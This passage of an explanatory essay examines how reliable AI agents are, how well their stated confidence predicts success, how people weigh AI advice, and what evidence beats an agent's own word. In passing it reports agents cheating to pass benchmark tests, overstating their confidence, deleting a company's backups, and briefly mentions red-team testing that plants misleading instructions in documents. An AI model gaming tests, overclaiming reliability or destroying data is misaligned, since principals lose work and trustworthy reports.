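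Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. On average, it was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A five-hour horizon would shrink to roughly two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. If each minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of success at length t is

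2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life of T, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p is T × log₂(1/p). That makes the 80% horizon 0.32T, the 99% horizon about T/69 and the 99.9% horizon about T/693.

A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27.

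METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), where b sets how fast the success rate falls. With b at about 0.58, the curve passes through both of Opus 4.5's measured horizons. The table compares this curve with a constant failure rate.

| Length of task | Success, constant failure rate | Success, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
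| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |

A principal who knew only the 50% horizon and used Ord's rule would expect Opus 4.5 to fail at 6% of 27-minute tasks, but the measured rate was 20%. An agent that can sometimes do half a day's work may therefore be unreliable at jobs that take a person half an hour. The measurements for any one model are noisy, so the real gap may be smaller. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, explains the same data by treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. The simplest form of this model predicts an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is also far above the measured 27 minutes.

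The uncertainty is much greater at 99% reliability. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about four minutes. With METR's type of curve through the same two points, it would be about seven seconds. Ord compared that type of curve with another that fits METR's data about equally well and found that their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. He called horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires such reliability.

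Ord made that comparison in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he also withdrew the idea that agents fail at a constant rate. New analysis had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working. If he is right, the manager could worry less once a migration had run smoothly for an hour.

Zhao shows that horizon curves can't establish that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, because the curves compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half, which are easier, have one of 16 hours. The average success rate is 73% for one-hour tasks and 45% for four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 73% success rate at one hour would fall to 28% at four. Agents therefore appear less likely to fail as they go, even though the failure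 rate within each task is constant, because the long tasks they complete are more likely to be the easy kind.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the evidence suggested that it rises. In METR's newer data, that result depended on how METR obtained the human times, and the method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Still, the manager has no good reason to stop watching after a first hour without problems.

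### Why the agent's own estimate is weakest here

If an agent fails at a fraction f of tasks, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n tasks without a failure, a principal can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Success rate to establish | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 60 |
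| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

If one of 3,000 trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Suvarna and colleagues ran each terminal task 32 times, which is unusually many for this field, but 32 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 9%. In the example at the start of this section, where a success gains 1 and a disaster loses 500, the agent is worth using only if disasters occur less than once in 501 tasks. Establishing that takes about 1,500 trials without a disaster.

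In *New Paper*, an article about their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before it no longer matters that its failures are unpredictable. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years.

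The manager would also learn little about the next migration from three thousand error-free runs on a copy of one database, and might have to repeat the tests after a software update.

An agent asked for its failure rate usually has even less evidence than a tester, since it has no record of its earlier jobs. Even the Brier-score training that Damani and colleagues used would do little to make it precise about rare failures. Claiming 99.9% when the truth is 99.5% adds only 0.004², or 0.000016, to the agent's average penalty. But the principal with 500 at stake who believed that claim would expect to gain 0.5 per task and would instead lose 1.5 on average.

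The usual way of asking makes this worse. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and described everything from 81 to 100 as "very confident". An agent that answers in whole numbers can't express the difference between 99.5% and 99.9%, and the "very confident" band covers both a system that fails one time in six and one that never fails. The little direct evidence on how finely models use the top of the scale is discouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top tenth of the scale, whether they were right or wrong.

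On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether a principal could raise the success rate by accepting only the work an agent was most confident about. For most models, this was no better than accepting work at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their successes. The results are imprecise because the test used 26 tasks, but they don't support the idea that an agent's high confidence rules out a rare failure.

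Pan and colleagues recommend testing deliberately for severe failures, since random tests seldom create the conditions that cause them. Testers can corrupt an agent's memory, plant misleading instructions in a document or make a tool fail halfway through a job. A few dozen of these runs may expose a fault that would otherwise take thousands to find. But the manager can't work out a failure rate from them unless she also knows how often those conditions arise in her company.

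### Can checks, retries and backups make up for it?

Unreliable agents can still be useful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be a good assistant, even if nobody should leave it to work alone.

A check like the engineer's review of the migration can make the agent that loses 500 on 0.5% of tasks worth using. If the check stops nine in ten of those losses, the average task gains about 0.75 before the cost of checking. But it has to catch the large losses, and a check that finds nine in ten of all mistakes may mostly be finding typing errors.

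Retries work when failures are independent and someone can recognise them. If attempts are independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each will succeed at least once in three attempts 99.2% of the time. A retry may well get past a server that was briefly unavailable, but an agent that has misunderstood the manager's tables will probably misunderstand them again. METR's repeated runs all ended the same way in 83% of cases, which suggests that many failures would recur on a retry.

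Asking a second copy of the agent to check the first has the same weakness. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the share of faults that two copies both miss could be much closer to 10%.

A retry can also do harm if the first attempt partly worked. An agent that sees an error message after sending a refund may send the refund again. Incorrect charges and refunds were already the most common violation on τ-bench.

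Reversible steps reduce the harm from failure without making it rarer. If undoing a disaster limits the manager's loss to 5 instead of 500, the average task is worth 0.995 − 0.025, or 0.97, even if the agent doesn't improve. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm consequential actions. They also want a separate program, which the agent can't switch off or alter, to check each action before it affects anything outside.

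Some effects can't be undone, such as a payment to a stranger or a leak of customer records. A backup is also useless if the agent can delete it, as happened at PocketOS, or if nobody notices the failure until the last good copy has expired. A missing column of invoices could easily go unnoticed that long. The manager could have the agent build the new database from a copy, keep the old one untouched until the month-end accounts come out right, and store a backup under a password the agent doesn't have. If the migration failed, she would have to repeat some work, but the company would still have its records.

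## How do people weigh an AI's stated confidence?

An overconfident estimate harms the manager only if she acts on it. When the agent puts its chance of completing the migration at 90%, she can accept the number, adjust it downward or ignore it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people weigh advice from other people, and more recently they have run similar experiments with advice from AI.

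### How far advice moves people

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, hears an adviser's answer and may then revise their own. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal found that people typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion (cited in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

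Suppose the manager thinks the agent has a 60% chance of success, and the agent says 90%. If she gives the agent's number a weight of one third, her estimate rises a third of the way, to 70%. That is below her 85% threshold, so she doesn't delegate. She would delegate only if the weight were above 0.83. Psychologists usually consider a weight of one third too low, since averaging two people's estimates tends to be more accurate. But some discounting is useful when the adviser is overconfident.

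People discount advice less when the adviser sounds sure. Price and Stone (2004) called this the confidence heuristic. Their participants compared two imaginary financial analysts who forecast whether shares would rise. Participants tended to prefer the analyst who gave more extreme probabilities, and to think he knew more, even though he was overconfident.

Confident advisers can lose this advantage once people see their mistakes. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. But when information about accuracy was missing or expensive, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right, and people made less effort to check them. The manager often can't easily check the agent's accuracy either, and she may give it several more jobs before she notices a faulty migration.

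### What people read into an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each answer, but most users see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how closely readers' confidence in an answer matches the model's. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they measured for trivia questions with P(True), the method Kadavath and colleagues had introduced.

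| Model and questions | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People's estimates were also much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the answers were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged GPT-3.5's answers on it about as well as everyone else did, with a calibration error of 0.289 compared with 0.292.

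In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer least when it began "I am not sure", more when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. A manager who asks an agent to explain its 90% confidence may therefore trust it more without being better able to judge whether it is right.

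The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates a model that chooses its words to fit its confidence, but nobody in the study used such a model.

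People judged the model's answers better but did not make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their own answers more accurate, because they rarely knew the answer themselves. A warning is more useful to the manager, who can turn to an engineer.

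Hedging can improve people's decisions. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers themselves, a benefit that would be lost if an AI hedged out of habit. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues also found that first-person doubt lowers trust, but they didn't test impersonal wording.

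### When the AI states no confidence

If an AI doesn't say how sure it is, people guess its confidence. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had people watch a decision-maker choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the decision-maker seemed, from 0 to 100. They watched both "another person" and "a robot", but the researchers had generated the choices and response times of both in the same way.

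In the first experiment, 113 people rated the decision-maker as more confident when it was quick, when the pattern was easy to see and when the choice was right. They also rated the robot as more confident than the person, at 54 on average compared with 46. The gap was 9 points when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. When the task was to say which of two countries had more people, the gap was 4 points. There was no overall difference on a more subjective task, naming the emotion on a face.

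Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and infer confidence from that. To test this, they showed viewers two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but viewers rated the one with the better start as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. So an agent that impresses its manager in the first week may seem more confident than it is for some time afterwards.

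People tend to answer faster when they are sure, but an AI system may reply quickly because its model is small or its servers are not busy, so speed is a poor clue to its confidence. These experiments used simulated robots and algorithms, and the effects could be larger or smaller with a chatbot that writes in fluent sentences.

One of the experiments measured advice-taking directly. After making a choice, 52 people saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen. They changed their minds in 29.5% of disagreements, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they did so more often for the algorithm. This result should be treated with caution because the averages from the statistical model appear to convert to switching rates of about 87% and 61%, which are inconsistent with an overall rate of 29.5%.

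### When an answer is always available

Before weighing an answer, a principal has to notice that she might be better off without one. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply "I don't know". Some could also consult a chatbot.

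The researchers chose both the questions and the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, so that its answers would almost always be wrong. If the chatbot had usually been right, a fall in "I don't know" replies might only have shown that people were sensibly following good advice.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers from the same chatbot | 44% | 3% |
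| 2: people also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI's answer appears unasked | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the three experiments run both with and without money at stake, people in the no-money versions got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the chatbot led them to give up right answers they would otherwise have reached. In the second experiment, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

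In the versions with money, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so a person should answer only when at least 50% sure. In the third experiment, people without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 32%, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76%, a loss of about 36 cents.

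Yet they may have acted sensibly given how sure they felt. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, well above the point at which answering pays, but only 17% of their answers were right. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment similarly made roughly rational choices based on inflated probabilities.

A financial penalty for errors helped a little. In the third experiment, people who faced one consulted the chatbot on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more right. The data didn't support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". The stakes were only a few cents, and a manager who could lose a database would presumably be more careful.

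These figures don't show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly, and people with such a model would have done well to rely on it. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

The participants followed the chatbot far more closely than the usual weight of a third would suggest, possibly because they could see its answer before settling on their own. Colombatto and Fleming's participants had already committed to a choice, and they kept it in about 70% of disagreements. The tasks were too different for a clean comparison, but writing down her own estimate before asking the agent for one would do the manager no harm.

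### When the stated confidence is wrong

If people rely on an AI's stated confidence, errors in that confidence should lead to errors in their own judgments. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle, saw an AI's answer labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then revise their own.

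The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was "moderately confident". Fregosi and colleagues call the eight calibrated and the seven miscalibrated, though they varied something closer to discrimination.

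Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the answer was right, and by 2 points when it didn't. The same advice with its labels reversed would have helped very little, and it might have made people who knew more considerably less accurate. In a pilot study, participants solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so a confident wrong answer could seldom replace a right one. An engineer who is right 95% of the time could lose much more accuracy by believing a confident agent.

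Understated confidence also led people to reject correct answers. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to keep it than to switch if the AI was only slightly confident, but more likely to switch if it was highly confident. This is direct evidence that an agent that understates its ability can cause a principal to miss out on good work.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87, a difference of 0.61. Advice with suitable labels averaged 2.21 and advice with unsuitable labels 2.09, a difference of only 0.12. If developers train or sell agents on ratings like these, they have more reason to make an agent sound sure than to make its confidence accurate.

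### From one answer to a whole job

In all these experiments, people judge one answer at a time, and they can read it and reject it if it looks wrong. A manager who hands a migration over to an agent has to decide before there is any work to read, and her one decision covers hundreds of steps. She has to rely on the agent's forecast and what she has seen it do before.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people form beliefs about an AI's accuracy. In their experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Biswas and colleagues call the choice people made delegation, but people were choosing whether to accept one output or act without the AI. How much they relied on the AI depended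 mainly on how accurate they believed it was.

Those beliefs carry over from one kind of task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher started the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh, because the AI's accuracy can differ between tasks. That seems too strict, since an AI that is good at one kind of work is often good at others. But a manager who has watched an agent tidy up emails for a month may expect too much of its database work.

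People also changed their beliefs in response to what they saw only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would require. Suppose the manager starts out 95% sure that the agent will complete a migration, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed jobs. The agent then completes seven of ten migrations. Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to (9.5 + 7)/20, or 82.5%, which is below her 85% threshold for delegating. If she moves only half as far, she ends at about 89% and keeps delegating.

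Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study the decision to delegate more directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples, using questions from 79 tasks, in which a participant saw whether a model or a person had answered one question correctly and predicted how the same model or person would do on another. They used these predictions to work out which questions people would give a model, then checked how well models answered them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would give them.

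This can happen with the manager's figures. Delegating a job instead of keeping it gains her $6,000 if the agent succeeds and loses her $34,000 if it fails. Suppose a weak agent makes such obvious mistakes that she trusts it with only ten simple jobs, at which it succeeds 95% of the time. She gains $4,000 per job on average, or $40,000 in total. A stronger agent impresses her with a difficult piece of code, so she gives it 50 jobs, and it succeeds at 80% of them. She now loses $2,000 per job on average, or $100,000 in total, even though the second agent may be better at every one of them.

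The study used question-and-answer tests, and its models are now old. No published experiment appears to have asked people to delegate several hours of work to an agent based on its stated chance of success, so nobody knows how much weight they would give that number.

### A number, a word or a refusal

An AI can express doubt as a number, in words or by declining to answer. These studies show what each is good for, but they don't compare all three on the same task.

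Words are easy to understand, and experiments on hedges and labels show that they can improve decisions when the AI applies them to the appropriate answers. But words are vague. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels over percentages partly because earlier studies had disagreed about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. That disagreement also means that a principal can't tell whether "highly confident" means 75% or 95%. The manager's threshold lies between the two, so she needs the percentage.

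A refusal spares the principal from having to weigh the AI's confidence, which may be its main attraction, since people readily accept the answers they get. But refusals can also withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model is wrong 25% of the time and uses a well-calibrated confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to discard more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, a user would get at most about 39 answers, of which about two would be wrong. The model would lose fewer right answers if its confidence score better distinguished them from wrong ones, but the paper puts typical AUROCs for factual questions at only 0.70 to 0.85.

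An agent that refuses jobs also has to choose the probability of success below which it will refuse, usually without information about how serious a failure would be. The manager would do better to get the agent's probability and apply her own threshold, provided she has some record of how often the agent succeeds when it says it is 90% confident. If she has staff who will accept whatever the agent produces, she could set the threshold herself and instruct the agent to decline any job below it.

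## What evidence predicts performance better than the AI's own word?

To apply her own threshold, the manager needs a good estimate of the probability of success, and the agent's estimate may not be the best one available. On terminal tasks, for example, GLM-5.2's forecasts were slightly less accurate than predicting its average success rate for every task.

Suppose the manager's company keeps a separate database for each customer and wants to move all of them over the coming year. She has to decide whether to give the agent standing permission to do this. Besides asking the agent, she could use any of these sources.

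| Evidence | How close it is to her jobs | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score | Someone else's tasks, tools and grading | Almost nothing |
| Outside predictor | Takes her job as input, but learned from other tasks | Describing or rating each job, if a predictor for her model exists |
| Record of past work | Her own jobs, possibly with an older version of the agent | Bookkeeping, and any failures while the record grows |
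| Trial on copies | Her own jobs, with the agent she would use | Running and grading every trial job |

### How benchmark scores mislead

A benchmark score is an average, so using it as a forecast gives every job the same chance of success. It may help the manager choose between two agents, but not decide which databases to give to either. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that such a forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 for individual tasks.

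A model's average score on a benchmark may itself be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had seen some of its problems or solutions in training. That can make a model look better than it is at new work. OpenAI also reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

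OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro affect some of the evidence on overconfidence, because Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 code-repair tasks from it. Suppose 30 of those tasks were broken and no agent could pass them. GPT-5.2-Codex would then have passed 35 of the 70 sound tasks, or 50%. If each model's average estimate was the same for the sound tasks as for the whole set, overconfidence on finished patches would fall from 38 points to 23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 34 to 22 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 55 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The real correction could be smaller, since some broken tasks may let bad work pass. All three models would still be heavily overconfident, but the broken tasks may account for a good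 part of the measured gap.

Work can also pass tests without being good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these had faults the tests missed, and others were too poorly written to keep.

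The maintainers also reviewed patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the passing AI patches fell short. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence about unsupervised delegation than about what the agents could achieve with a reviewer.

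An agent may pass a test by cheating, for instance by finding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The difference could change the manager's decision. For a migration that would take an engineer four hours, the three horizons imply success rates of 78%, 96% and 99%, assuming Ord's constant failure rate, which was too generous to Claude Opus 4.5. Only the lowest is below her 85% threshold. She should give little weight to the highest, because it counts cheating as success, and an agent that cheated would not have migrated her data. The lowest may be too pessimistic, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. She can't simply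 choose the middle estimate either, because METR did not consider the measurements robust.

### Rating the task and the model on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues, led from the University of Cambridge, developed a way to forecast whether a model will succeed at an individual task. They rate the task's demands on 18 scales, measure how much demand the model can handle on each, and compare the two. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves, which matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

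Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and each higher level cuts that share by a factor of ten, to one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written guidelines with examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

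To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers look at how its success rate falls as the demand on that scale rises. They leave out questions that demand more on any other scale than on this one, since the model might fail those for a different reason. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the questions at level 4, so a principal who needs reliable work should give it jobs well below that level.

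One of the profiled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, is a fairly small reasoning model. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. The table shows its results on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning.

| Benchmark | What a typical question demands | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative 2, logical 1, inductive 0 | 90.5% |
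| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, with similar other demands | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around 4, and as high as 5 on some scales | 13.3% |

The GSM8K questions are far below the model's limits. Zhou and colleagues expect that the model would do only slightly worse on them if its quantitative reasoning dropped from 4.5 to 3, but much worse if it dropped to 1. A single score for "reasoning" isn't enough to predict performance on GPQA, because the model can follow the argument in a question and still lack the chemistry knowledge to answer it.

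Comparing the numbers by eye gives only a rough forecast. A separate predictor, trained for each of 15 models, estimates the probability of success on a given question. It combines many simple decision trees, using the question's 18 ratings and one more for how easy the answer is to guess. Each predictor was tested on questions left out of its training data.

| Questions in the test | AUROC | Calibration error |
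|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Another predictor was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict success directly from the text of the question. It ranked familiar tasks about as well as the predictor based on ratings, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and lost much more accuracy on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the predictor based on ratings took about four seconds on a laptop. Most of the work in the ratings method comes earlier, when someone has to rate thousands of questions and run the model being assessed on them.

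Microsoft, which helped develop the method, reports in *ADeLe* that it predicts performance with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.882 that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o. If so, it measures how well the method ranked tasks by the model's likelihood of success, not how often its predictions were right.

These scores are hard to compare with the AUROCs of around 0.6 that agents achieved when judging themselves on code repairs. Zhou and colleagues' questions range from simple date arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics, and tasks are much easier to rank when some are trivial and others nearly impossible. They also did not ask the models for their own confidence on the same questions. They cite earlier research in which models' own uncertainty was no better a guide than outside predictors, and the performance of the judge that Xiao and colleagues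 trained on eight models' records also favors using an outside predictor. The evidence for using one is therefore reasonably good, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

The method isn't ready for the manager's migrations. Its questions have short, checkable answers, and the models tested had no tools and date from early 2025 or before. The strongest models got some of the hardest questions right, so the estimates of their highest abilities are partly extrapolated. The manager could still use the idea by considering what each migration requires of the agent. A database with undocumented tables requires a lot of inference from little information, while one with 900 ordinary tables mostly requires avoiding mistakes for a long time. An agent may be much better at one than the other.

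### A separate record for each kind of job

The manager's own records come from the work she cares about, but a single success rate can hide large differences between kinds of job. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the short problems and Claude solved 89.5%. On longer problems that depended on other software, Claude solved 56.5% and GPT-4o solved 38.0%.

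CADMAS-CTX is a method for choosing which agent in a team should do a task. It keeps a separate record for each combination of agent, skill and context, where the context is how hard the task is, whether its steps depend on each other and whether it needs tools. It also subtracts a penalty when there is little evidence, so that two lucky results don't outweigh a long record.

Each record consists of two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. They start from the agent's own claim. If the agent claims a probability c and the claim has a weight of κ jobs, α starts at κc and β at κ(1 − c). Each success then adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The estimated success rate is

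m = α / (α + β),

its standard deviation is

s = √(m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)),

and the agent's score is m − 0.5s. An agent hands a task to a colleague only if the colleague's score is more than 0.05 above its own.

Suppose the manager's agent claims a 90% success rate on large databases with linked tables, and she weights that claim as heavily as two completed jobs. Then α starts at 1.8 and β at 0.2. After three successes and one failure, α is 4.8 and β is 1.2. The estimated rate is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the score is 0.72. If the next migration fails, β rises to 2.2, the estimated rate falls to 0.69, and the score falls to 0.60. An agent with the same 80% rate over about 100 jobs would score 0.78, and one more failure would hardly change its score.

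These formulas can overrate an untested agent that is overconfident. If it claims 90%, it starts with a score of 0.81, which is higher than that of the agent with 80% over 100 jobs. If it claims 100%, the formulas apply no penalty. A single failure lowers the score of the agent that claimed 90% to 0.48, but that failure could destroy a customer's database. The manager can avoid the problem by ignoring the claim and starting both numbers at 1. An untested agent then scores 0.36 and has to raise its score by working on copies or low-stakes jobs.

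Qiao tested the method on 300 reported software problems from SWE-bench Lite, using two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the agents fixed 31.4% of the problems, compared with 22.3% when they kept only one record per skill. Almost all the improvement came from problems with linked steps, where the rate rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With one record per skill, too many of these problems had gone to an agent that was good at small edits.

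On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, Qiao reports a rise from 38.1% to 44.2%. The higher figure is inconsistent with the success rates reported for the easiest and hardest tasks. With those rates and the number of tasks at each level, even a perfect score on the middle level would produce only about 40% overall. The idea of separate records is sound and old, but the size of the benefit needs independent confirmation.

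Dividing the record too finely also does harm, because it leaves few jobs in each category. When Qiao used 12 contexts on GAIA instead of three, reported accuracy fell from 44.2% to 39.5%. A manager with a few dozen migrations a year should probably keep two or three categories, such as documented and undocumented databases.

A principal who has no records of her own may use other people's, though these can be misleading. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes sorting results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, into 30 types of task, so that a principal can see which model tends to win at each type. But the site records which answer people preferred, and people can prefer an answer because it sounds sure.

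A seller's success stories are even less useful. Pan and colleagues won't calculate failure rates from incident reports that don't give the amount of use, and success rates can't be calculated without it either. Twenty happy customers may be twenty out of twenty-one or twenty out of two hundred.

### Why the manager's impression is weak evidence

A manager who keeps no record of an agent's performance still forms an opinion of it by working with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) tested how reliable such opinions are. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

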